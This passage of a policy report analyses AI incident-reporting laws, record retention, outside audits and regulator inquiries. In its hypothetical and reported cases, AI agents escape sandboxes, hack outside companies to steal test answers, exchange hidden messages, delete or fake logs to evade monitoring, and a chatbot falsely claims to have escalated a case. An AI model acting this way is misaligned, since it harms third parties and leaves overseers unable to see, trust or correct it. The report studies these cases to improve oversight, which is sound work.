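| New York RAISE Act | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
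| All three states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The police or another suitable authority | 24 hours | Discovering that risk |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |

California's reporting deadline is the loosest because the statute doesn't explain when a company has "discovered" an incident. A company could argue that it discovered nothing until its investigation ended. The Illinois General Assembly ruled out that argument by starting the reporting period when the company learns enough facts, whatever it has concluded from them.

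*Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Legislature, 2026) has two reporting triggers that can fall on different days. If a company learns the decisive facts on Monday and its lawyers conclude on Friday that the event qualifies, the statute doesn't specify which day counts. Monday is the safer reading, because the reasonable-belief trigger would be pointless if a company could always wait for its lawyers. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* also describes a duty that applies whenever a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

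The 24-hour rule applies only when the event is already a critical safety incident, so it doesn't cover every danger to life that a company learns about. The warning goes to whichever authority can help, which may not be the office that receives the ordinary report. A cautious company will therefore send the warning and also file the ordinary report.

The European Commission's Code gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights), ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Companies have longer to report a death than a breach, presumably because an attack can spread to other victims within days, while working out whether a model contributed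 to a death takes time.

The Code's infrastructure deadline applies even if a company only reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption, according to the Dutch group ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The Future of Life Institute says companies must also watch news reports, research papers and incident databases for signs that their models were involved in an incident.

The EU report is also much longer than California's. It covers the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the model's role, the company's corrective actions and the root cause. Few companies could establish all of that in two days, so the Code lets them begin with an initial report. They then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The three states let companies amend a report but don't require them to.

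In California, a large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law set the same maximum for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for each later one.

### An incident discovered on a Monday morning

Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier sections, sells a frontier model in the United States and Europe and uses a copy of the model to maintain its own software. At 09:00 on Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer finds that this copy reached the internet over the weekend. It used a stolen password to enter a parcel company's servers and copied customer files. Then it deleted the log entries that would have alerted Larkspur's monitoring team. Nobody is hurt, and the parcel company will spend about $200,000 on repairs.

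In the three states, most of the definition clearly doesn't fit. Nobody touched the model's weights or suffered an injury, and the damage is one five-thousandth of the $1 billion threshold. The remaining part of the definition is deception. The model hid its actions from the people monitoring it during routine work rather than in a test.

It is hard to judge whether the incident shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, but Larkspur should report it. Its lawyers could argue that a parcel company isn't a power grid and that using a stolen password takes little skill. However, the catastrophe described in Larkspur's own framework is an unsupervised break-in at a power company, and one of the framework's protections is that internal copies have no connection to outside networks. The model got past that protection and concealed that it had done so.

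Under the EU Code, an attack that exposes a company's customer files is probably a serious cybersecurity breach, which Larkspur would have to report within five days. Larkspur doesn't have to decide whether the model deceived anyone.

Larkspur's deadlines are therefore:

- 09:00 on Thursday, March 4, for New York and Illinois
- Saturday, March 6, for the EU's AI Office
- Tuesday, March 16, for California

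If Larkspur files with the AI Office on March 6, its first update is due by April 3. If it resolves the incident on April 10, the final report is due by June 9.

Changing one fact can change the answer:

| What is different | California | New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model didn't touch its logs or deceive Larkspur in any other way | No report | No report | March 6 |
| The break-in made a conveyor belt start up and injure a worker | March 16, as loss of control | 09:00 on March 4, as loss of control | March 6 |
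| The conveyor belt is still running and could kill someone | Also 09:00 on March 2, to the emergency services | Also 09:00 on March 2, to the emergency services | March 6 |
| The servers belonged to a water company, and the supply is seriously and irreversibly disrupted | March 16, or March 2 if lives are at risk | March 4, or March 2 if lives are at risk | March 3 |

If someone had been injured, Larkspur would no longer have to argue about deception or catastrophic risk. If the logs had not been deleted, Larkspur would have nothing to report in any of the three states, even though the parcel company would have suffered the same attack.

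A company may also learn the facts late. Suppose that on Monday the engineer sees only a gap in the logs that a disk fault might explain, and learns about the deletion and the break-in at 15:00 on Wednesday. The deadlines then move to 15:00 on Saturday, March 6, for New York and Illinois; Monday, March 8, for the EU; and Thursday, March 18, for California. To rely on these later dates, Larkspur needs a record of who learned what and when.

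None of the three state laws specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's, so Larkspur should assume that the clock starts when the engineer learns of an incident, not when the legal department does. But the previous section gave the recipient of an odd observation two working days to reply, which would use up 48 of the 72 hours. Any observation that involves an outside system or a model hiding its actions should therefore go straight to an on-call manager who can decide, even on weekends, whether to report it. That manager should work to the shortest deadline, file what Larkspur knows, and correct it later.

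### Why California didn't require a report on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. Agents built on the models broke out through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. Some people at OpenAI had noticed early signs in May, as the previous section described.

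At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The office's conclusion is understandable, because nobody was killed or injured and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that category's elements in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published by the Institute for Law & AI. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the exclusion for evaluations arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not an attack on a real company. They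 considered materially increased catastrophic risk the most difficult element, because the attack caused limited financial harm and was far removed from mass injury.

The case for requiring a report became stronger after the hearing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left one another secret messages, and 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, which is a very clear example of deceiving a developer's monitoring. Whether catastrophic risk has increased is debatable, but hundreds of agents jointly attacking a company while falsifying their records is at least some evidence that it has. Mission Local doesn't report which element Snow thought was missing, or whether the office reconsidered after the investigation.

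### Whether this is a gap in the law

Arnold and Llerena object that companies must know too much before the law requires them to report. Governments collect incident reports to find out whether a risk is growing, but under the deception category a company doesn't have to report until the incident has demonstrated that the risk is growing. By the time one of the other categories applies, people have been hurt, and the government will probably have heard about the incident from the news.

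Several legislators are also dissatisfied. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when the law passed. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first summary may contain very little if the office keeps reading the definition as it did in August.

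Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He may be right, because that bill would have counted a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, as an incident without requiring an injury. But it also required that the incident "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised a similar objection. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, called the veto of SB 1047 a mistake, although his state's law now has the same definition as SB 53.

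The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That makes sense for routine incidents, because AI companies, like other large businesses, constantly face phishing emails and stolen laptops, and reports on all of them would make the important ones hard to find. The Hugging Face incident was different because an AI company's models attacked someone else. A rule limited to attacks by a developer's own models would produce far fewer reports than one covering every incident, and they would be the ones a state most needs to see.

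Large developers have another duty that might bring such an event to the state's attention. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. However, a company that does no assessments has no summary to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty like this can reward companies for skipping assessments or doing them badly, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for the assessments.

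If a developer's model attacks another company, none of the three state laws requires the developer to notify that company. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, but a smaller victim might not, and it would need to know sooner than any state office.

### Proposals to change the reporting rule

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defines these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger protections to stop models from getting around a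 company's internal security.

This definition would fix the most obvious problem by covering the attacks on Hugging Face and on Larkspur's parcel company without requiring proof of deception or catastrophic risk. The word "could" might also bring in near misses. But the definition fits the incident OpenAI had just been through rather closely. It would leave out a model that disabled its monitoring and stayed inside the company, and a thief who copied a model's weights. A government could learn at least as much about future danger from those events as from the theft of a set of test answers.

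Arnold and Llerena propose a broader rule under which companies would report loss of control and model theft even if nobody was harmed. Companies would also report events that reveal a failure of safety or security, or unexpected abilities in fields such as biology and hacking. Regulators could adjust this list and investigate, because a date and a short description are not enough to understand an incident. In the Hugging Face case, regulators would also need to know how hard it was to escape from the sandbox, what instructions the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice.

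They would also allow more time for incidents that don't need an emergency response, and let a company send a brief notice while it is still containing the problem and a full report afterward. The two-stage report is the best part of the proposal, because engineers shouldn't have to write a root-cause analysis in the middle of an attack. It is also close to what the EU Code already does. The extra time suits the full report better than the first notice, since other companies may have the same software flaw and need to know quickly.

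None of these changes seems to have become law. California's legislative session ended ten days after OpenAI's request. In November, *Trust but Verify* still called for California to make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Governor Newsom's proposals that month would go further than SB 53 in several ways.

A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Critical safety incident" isn't one of them, so legislators would have to revisit the reporting rule on their own initiative. New York may be able to move faster, because its new office can write regulations. The office could explain what evidence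 shows a materially increased risk, though it can't rewrite the statute's definition.

### Why most deaths linked to chatbots are not reportable

Suppose a teenager dies by suicide after months of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged him. The company has no critical safety incident to report, because one death is far below the catastrophic threshold, nobody has stolen the model's weights, and the company has not lost control of the model in the usual sense. The model was answering a user, as it was built to do. A lawyer for the family might argue that a chatbot that ignores its safety training is out of control, but that reading is much broader than what the phrase normally means.

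Mass violence by a user usually falls outside the definition too. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people and injured about 25, fewer than the "more than 50" the law requires. Even with 60 victims, the shooting would not have qualified just because the shooter had discussed violence with ChatGPT, because the definition also depends on what the model did, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because a user's plan to kill someone is not a critical safety incident, however imminent the danger.

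Other reporting duties cover only part of this gap. California's SB 243 requires a yearly count of crisis referrals, but none of the five state chatbot laws described earlier makes a company report an individual death. In the United States, telling the police about a threat is generally voluntary. The EU's Digital Services Act may require it if the act covers chatbots.

The EU Code comes closest to requiring companies to report a death. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to even one death. If a chatbot encouraged a suicide, the company could therefore have ten days to report it after learning of its model's involvement, perhaps from a news story or a lawsuit. Companies will probably dispute what "indirectly" means, because suicides usually have several causes.

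A similar duty in the United States would need to define carefully which deaths companies must report. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, so about 90,000 of a chatbot's billion users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on anyone. Reporting every such death would be impossible and would reveal almost nothing about the chatbot. The rule for medical devices is a better starting point. US manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration after learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death. A chatbot company could be required to report a death if there was a credible complaint, or a conversation in which the model encouraged suicide or gave instructions for it. The company would not have to admit that its product caused the death, and a regulator could check whether the same failure had occurred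 before.

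## Keeping evidence and letting outsiders check it

After an incident, officials will want to know whether the company was following its own safety framework. SB 53 penalizes large developers that don't follow theirs, but the state needs evidence of what a company did to enforce that rule. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing on the Hugging Face attack, according to Mission Local.

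A published framework shows only that a company made a promise. To show that it kept the promise, the company needs records that staff made at the time and that an outsider can trace back to the raw results. At Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier sections, a summary of the filter test would say that the filters stopped 961 of 1,000 new attack requests, and readers would have no reason to doubt it. But someone who compared those requests with the old ones could find in an afternoon that 300 were edited copies.

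### What the public learns about each model

SB 53's basic transparency report is due by the day a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. It gives basic product information: the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework for that model. It can include these summaries in a system card, the long technical document that companies often publish with a model.

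The summary of steps taken under the framework is the most useful part for checking compliance because it connects general promises to one model. Larkspur could list each commitment and the date it carried it out. But the California Legislature asked only for summaries, so a company might get away with writing only that it assessed the model under its framework and found the risk acceptable.

A false summary is riskier for a company than a thin one, because SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially misleading statements about their compliance. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Larkspur could probably rely on this exemption for the 961 figure until the engineer reported the copies. Its defense would be much weaker if it left the figure uncorrected after that.

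The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but excludes sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. A company therefore needs no transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, however capable the model is.

### What officials receive

For those unreleased models, the main record that leaves the company is a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, which it sends to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually every quarter. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request.

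SB 53 explicitly lets the office and the attorney general send incident reports and employees' warnings to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries, so even other officials might not see them. Some secrecy makes sense, since a summary might explain how a model gets around its monitoring. But SB 53 doesn't give the office a right to see the assessment behind a summary, so its staff have to rely on the company's interpretation of its own tests.

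Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office much more. In a model report, each company describes the model, explains why it considers the risks acceptable, and states what changes would invalidate that reasoning. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators. For each relevant evaluation, the company must supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more.

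A sample of just five requests can expose a widespread problem. Since 30% of Larkspur's requests were copies, there is an 83% chance that five random ones would include at least one copy. An official would still need the old requests to recognize it as a copy.

A company normally sends the AI Office its model report by the time the model goes on the EU market, with no redactions except those required by national-security law. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report. It generally updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. The public receives at most a summary of the report.

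### What to keep and for how long

SB 53 sets only one retention period, five years, and it applies only to text that a developer redacts. The law doesn't say when the five years begin, and the rule doesn't cover the test logs or decisions behind the document. Larkspur could publish a report with no redactions and delete the logs of all 200 simulated attacks the next day without breaking this rule. But it would break its own framework, which lists those logs as evidence on file.

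The EU Code requires companies to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and protections for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep a record of their key decisions about risk that they can show the AI Office on request.

| Record | Retention period | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| California transparency report | None stated | The public |
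| Unredacted original of a published document | Five years | No outsider automatically; in Illinois, the auditor sees the full framework from 2028 |
| California internal-use summary | None stated | Emergency-services staff with a specific need to know |
| EU model report | Ten years for the technical documentation behind it | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Test logs and results | None in SB 53; ten years for descriptions of evaluations under the EU Code | The company; the AI Office can request the descriptions and more samples |
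| Deployment decisions | None in SB 53 | The company; the AI Office on request |

A company that sells in both places should keep the raw logs and signed decisions for ten years too, because a description of a test is hard to check without the results. The decision record should identify the exact model version, the results the decision-maker had seen, any objections and the time of signing. The time matters because a memo written after the launch is poor evidence of why the company launched.

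Files about users need a different rule because they contain private conversations, but deleting them after a few months is too soon. OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the attack, and the lawsuits followed the attack. A company can keep the short case record described earlier, including the relevant passages, and delete the rest of the user's history sooner.

### An audit of one promise

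Larkspur promises in its framework that only verified security companies may run its model unattended for more than an hour. When a connection has run for 60 minutes with nobody at the keyboard, software checks the account against a list of verified companies and disconnects the account if it isn't listed. Before adding a company to the list, an employee checks its registration and calls two of its clients, and a colleague signs the file.

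An auditor reads the procedure and watches the timer cut off a test account. On paper, the control does what the framework promises.

She then checks whether it worked for real customers over the past three months. Larkspur offers her its record of connections that lasted more than an hour, and every one belongs to a verified company. That proves very little, because the timer cut off everyone else's connections at 60 minutes. So she asks for the raw usage logs and treats connections from the same account as one run if they are less than five minutes apart. She finds 8,000 unattended runs of more than an hour and picks 80 at random.

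| What she finds | Runs |
|---|---|
| Verified company with a complete file | 71 |
| Company on the list, but with no second signature | 5 |
| Customer that nobody had verified | 4 |

She calls the five companies with unsigned files and finds that all are genuine security firms. Larkspur's staff had skipped a step, but the model had not reached anyone it shouldn't have. The other four runs broke the promise. Those customers' software disconnected every 59 minutes and reconnected immediately, which reset the timer. One customer had left the model working alone for nine hours.

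Four in 80 is 5%, which would mean about 400 of the 8,000 runs. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 1,000. The auditor can conclude that Larkspur broke its framework and that the timer works only on unbroken connections, but not that any of these customers attacked anyone or that one hour was the right limit.

Even if she had found no exceptions in the sample of 80 runs, the true rate could still have been as high as 3.7%, or nearly 300 of the 8,000 runs. But now that she knows the pattern, Larkspur can search all the runs for it.

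The most important decision in this audit was which records to sample from. Anthropic faced the same decision when it looked for real incidents. In July 2026, it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet.

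Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts. The company noticed them in August while assembling files for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

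The fourth incident was found because someone outside the company was going to look at the files. Finding it also depended on retention, since a company that deleted its test logs after six months would no longer have had the transcript. The wider search is fairly reassuring, although Anthropic relied on Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models. An outsider could test how well Claude does this by planting some disguised break-ins among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

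### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois's yearly audits will assess whether a large frontier developer has substantially complied with its framework and how good its internal controls are, including how much authority the senior people responsible actually have.

Larkspur's timer shows how much depends on the word "substantially". The control worked for about 95% of long runs, but one unverified customer could cause the attack that the framework is meant to prevent. An auditor should therefore consider how many exceptions there were, what they could have led to, and how the company responded when it learned about them.

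The auditor can test whether the head of cyber risk has real authority by looking up the occasions when test results were close to a limit and checking what that person did. If they have not delayed a release in three years, it may be because every model was ready on time. But if the files also show two results below the limit and a launch the same week, the head of cyber risk has little authority in practice.

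The auditor must be independent of the developer. At a minimum, that should rule out anyone who owns the developer's shares or helped build what they are checking. For example, the firm that built Larkspur's simulated utility networks shouldn't audit the tests that use them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar standard for the evaluators the company works with, who shouldn't hold equity in it or depend on it financially or operationally. Independence is difficult because the developer pays for the audit. A firm that earns 60% of its income from Larkspur may be more hesitant to report bad news than one that earns 2%.

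A compliance audit is also only as demanding as the framework it checks against. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, an auditor checking compliance with that framework would have little to test in how Anthropic uses its own models. The auditor could report full compliance, and readers might take that to mean internal use was safe.

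### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses whether its models are safe, which is a separate question from whether the company followed its rules. The section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, makes eight claims. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company could probably limit much of the harm.

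Three METR researchers examined one section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October and published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied only on the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments.

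Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, not the company's safeguards or training, and this reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This objection is serious because readers learn very little from a finding of low risk if the assessment would probably have found low risk even when the risk was higher.

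Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since details of what monitoring misses could help an attacker, or a model, avoid it. But the public version gave readers too favorable a picture, and only an outsider who had seen the full text could tell them so.

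In its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. For a March review of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also received a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The October reviewers had less information, so some of their doubts may reflect what the report left out rather than what Anthropic had failed to do.

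### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to give outsiders more than documents. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers would get access similar to an employee's, and compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. The researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four groups.

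| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | METR; SecureBio and Accenture have less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | For METR, roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | What falls within each group's agreed scope |
| Control over publication | No veto over METR; tighter limits on the others | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
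| Redactions | For METR, only narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information |

METR's terms at Anthropic are better for finding problems that nobody thought to look for. An assessor with a fixed scope may have to stop just where the evidence suggests looking further. If Larkspur had hired one to examine its filters, for instance, the assessor might never have seen the usage logs that exposed the timer. OpenAI's use of four groups has a different advantage, because they bring different skills and one may notice what another misses. OpenAI's right to request delays matters most before a launch, when a two-week delay may push a finding past the release.

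METR may also say publicly whether it considers Anthropic's redactions justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. This discourages the company from redacting material merely because it is embarrassing.

Redaction can still leave the public with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, the company could redact any non-public information, much more than the narrow categories in its October announcement.

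METR handled this well by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who can't see that evidence can't tell whether they would have interpreted it differently.

The deeper access produced a more pointed finding than reading documents might have. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive internal data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

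### What the investigation of OpenAI left out

OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but set limits that kept them from examining the company's own conduct.

Mission Local reports that the researchers could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. That period began after OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May and ended three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to assess how effective its safeguards were, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it investigated and fixed the problem. They also agreed not to examine whether it had acted properly on what it knew.

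Calvin thought the researchers did a good job but said the report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". The study they had agreed to do didn't cover that subject. The report can explain how 700 agents joined an attack, but not why the signs in May didn't lead anyone to stop the test, which is the important question for a company's escalation process.

A narrow investigation was still much better than none. For example, the investigators found that the agents had falsified their logs. If evaluators who study models aren't the right people to judge OpenAI's management, as the company could argue, it should have asked someone else to do it. Any company that commissions a review like this should at least let the investigators examine the evidence from the first warning through to the repair.

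### Whether outsiders can audit safety yet

The best argument for compulsory audits is that companies can withdraw voluntary access. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, describes how social media companies did this. Belli co-founded a machine-learning ethics team at Twitter when platforms were opening their data to researchers. But in 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta shut down a widely used research tool in 2024. Chatbots are even harder to study from outside because only the user and the company see a conversation.

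Belli points to European food law as a model. The law defines what "safe" means, businesses must document their procedures, and national authorities take samples and test them against the legal criteria.

A food inspector can count the bacteria in a cheese sample, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature for this reason. The field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could prove wrong. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

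Cotra's objection is convincing against audits that would certify a model as safe, but much less so against audits that check whether a company kept its promises. The auditor who found the 59-minute reconnections needed only the logs and a clear commitment to compare them with, not a theory of misalignment. Illinois was therefore right to require compliance audits without waiting for the science to mature. The auditor's report should state plainly that it doesn't certify the model as safe, because companies will be tempted to advertise it as if it did.

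Outside reviewers' dependence on the company is harder to deal with. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR, and the two organizations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to turn down the audit.

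METR has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic several times, which suggests that its reviewers can resist the pressure. But Gyges is right about authority, because SB 53 wouldn't stop Anthropic from ending METR's access after a critical report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

A legal duty like Illinois's solves part of this problem, because a developer can't skip the audit. But the developer might still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. US securities rules discourage this by requiring public companies to disclose when they change auditors and whether they had disagreed with the previous one. Illinois could apply the same rule to AI developers before the first audits begin in 2028.

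## How regulators investigate and judge internal processes

Unlike outside reviewers, whom a company chooses and can usually dismiss, regulators can investigate without the company's consent, compel it to hand over documents, and use those documents in court. In the United States, regulators investigating chatbot companies have relied mainly on consumer-protection law. No federal law specifically requires these companies to test for harm to children, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). Investigators therefore look for differences between what a company told the public and what it did.

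Four American demands show what they ask for:

| Demand | Testing | Monitoring | Complaints | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC orders to seven companies, September 2025 | Every assessment before release, with its thresholds | Methods, and the qualifications of the staff | Monthly counts by topic and age group | Monthly counts of escalated complaints; concerns raised by staff |
| Letter from 42 attorneys general, December 2025 | Tests before release, with published results | A public log of incidents and response times | Summary statistics; reporting channels that work | Named executives; a protocol for telling police, parents or clinicians |
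| Subpoena to OpenAI from 42 attorneys general, June 2026 | Policies on testing before release | User engagement and sycophancy | No public detail | Internal policies in general |
| Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI, August 2026 | All policies for safe model evaluations | How OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack | Harm to anyone affected | Everyone who raised a concern about model testing |

### The FTC's orders to seven companies

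The FTC sent its orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI under its section 6(b) power, which lets it study an industry without a specific law-enforcement purpose. A company that receives an order still has to answer it. DLA Piper (2025) explains that the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the order, and that the company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel it.

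The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to answer 23 groups of questions, most of them covering the period since January 2022. A company official had to swear to the answers. The order's definition of a companion product is broad enough to include a general assistant that offers advice or emotional support.

Some of the FTC's questions would be uncomfortable even for a company with a good process. For each release, the company had to list every protection it considered or tested, including those it rejected, and give its reasons. It also had to give the job title of whoever approved the release. The FTC defined "document" to include drafts, Slack messages and work-related messages on employees' own phones, so it would receive the deleted passages of a policy as well as the final version.

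The monthly counts let investigators check a company's account without visiting it. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier sections, receives 12,000 complaints in May and escalates 240 of them. In June, after it releases a new model, complaints double to 24,000, and it again escalates 240. It looks as if Larkspur's staff can handle about 240 serious complaints a month and have started dismissing cases they would have escalated in May, though the extra complaints may have been trivial. An investigator would ask to read a sample of the complaints they closed in June.

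The study was still unfinished nine months later, in June 2026, when FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said its findings would inform the agency's enforcement strategy (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). He also told MLex (2026) that the agency had chosen only a few companies so that the study wouldn't describe an industry that had already changed. DLA Piper notes that the FTC doesn't use answers to a 6(b) order for law enforcement, but they can still help it decide what to investigate next.

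The FTC began gathering evidence for possible lawsuits on October 14, 2026, when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Curi's source said the agency also plans to make executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, whose report, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), dates the investigation to the summer. The demands would let the agency compare the companies' marketing materials with their safeguards.

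### What state attorneys general have asked for

A coalition of 42 attorneys general (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2025) sent the December 2025 letter to 13 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The letter makes 16 demands and gives companies until January 16, 2026 to commit to them (Iowa Attorney General, 2025). It mainly targets sycophantic outputs, which flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth, and "delusional" outputs, which are false or likely to mislead.

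The attorneys general made several demands about how companies run themselves. They wanted decisions about model safety kept separate from those about revenue, and executives' performance reviews tied to safety. They suggested a 24-hour response to high-risk outputs. They also wanted companies to test their reporting channels "to ensure they work". This is sensible, because ChatGPT once told a user it had escalated his case when it had no way to do so. The item on protecting employees who raise concerns is poorly drafted, because its first instruction is about user complaints.

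A letter can't force a company to do any of this, but a company that received one will find it hard to argue in court later that nobody had warned it about sycophancy.

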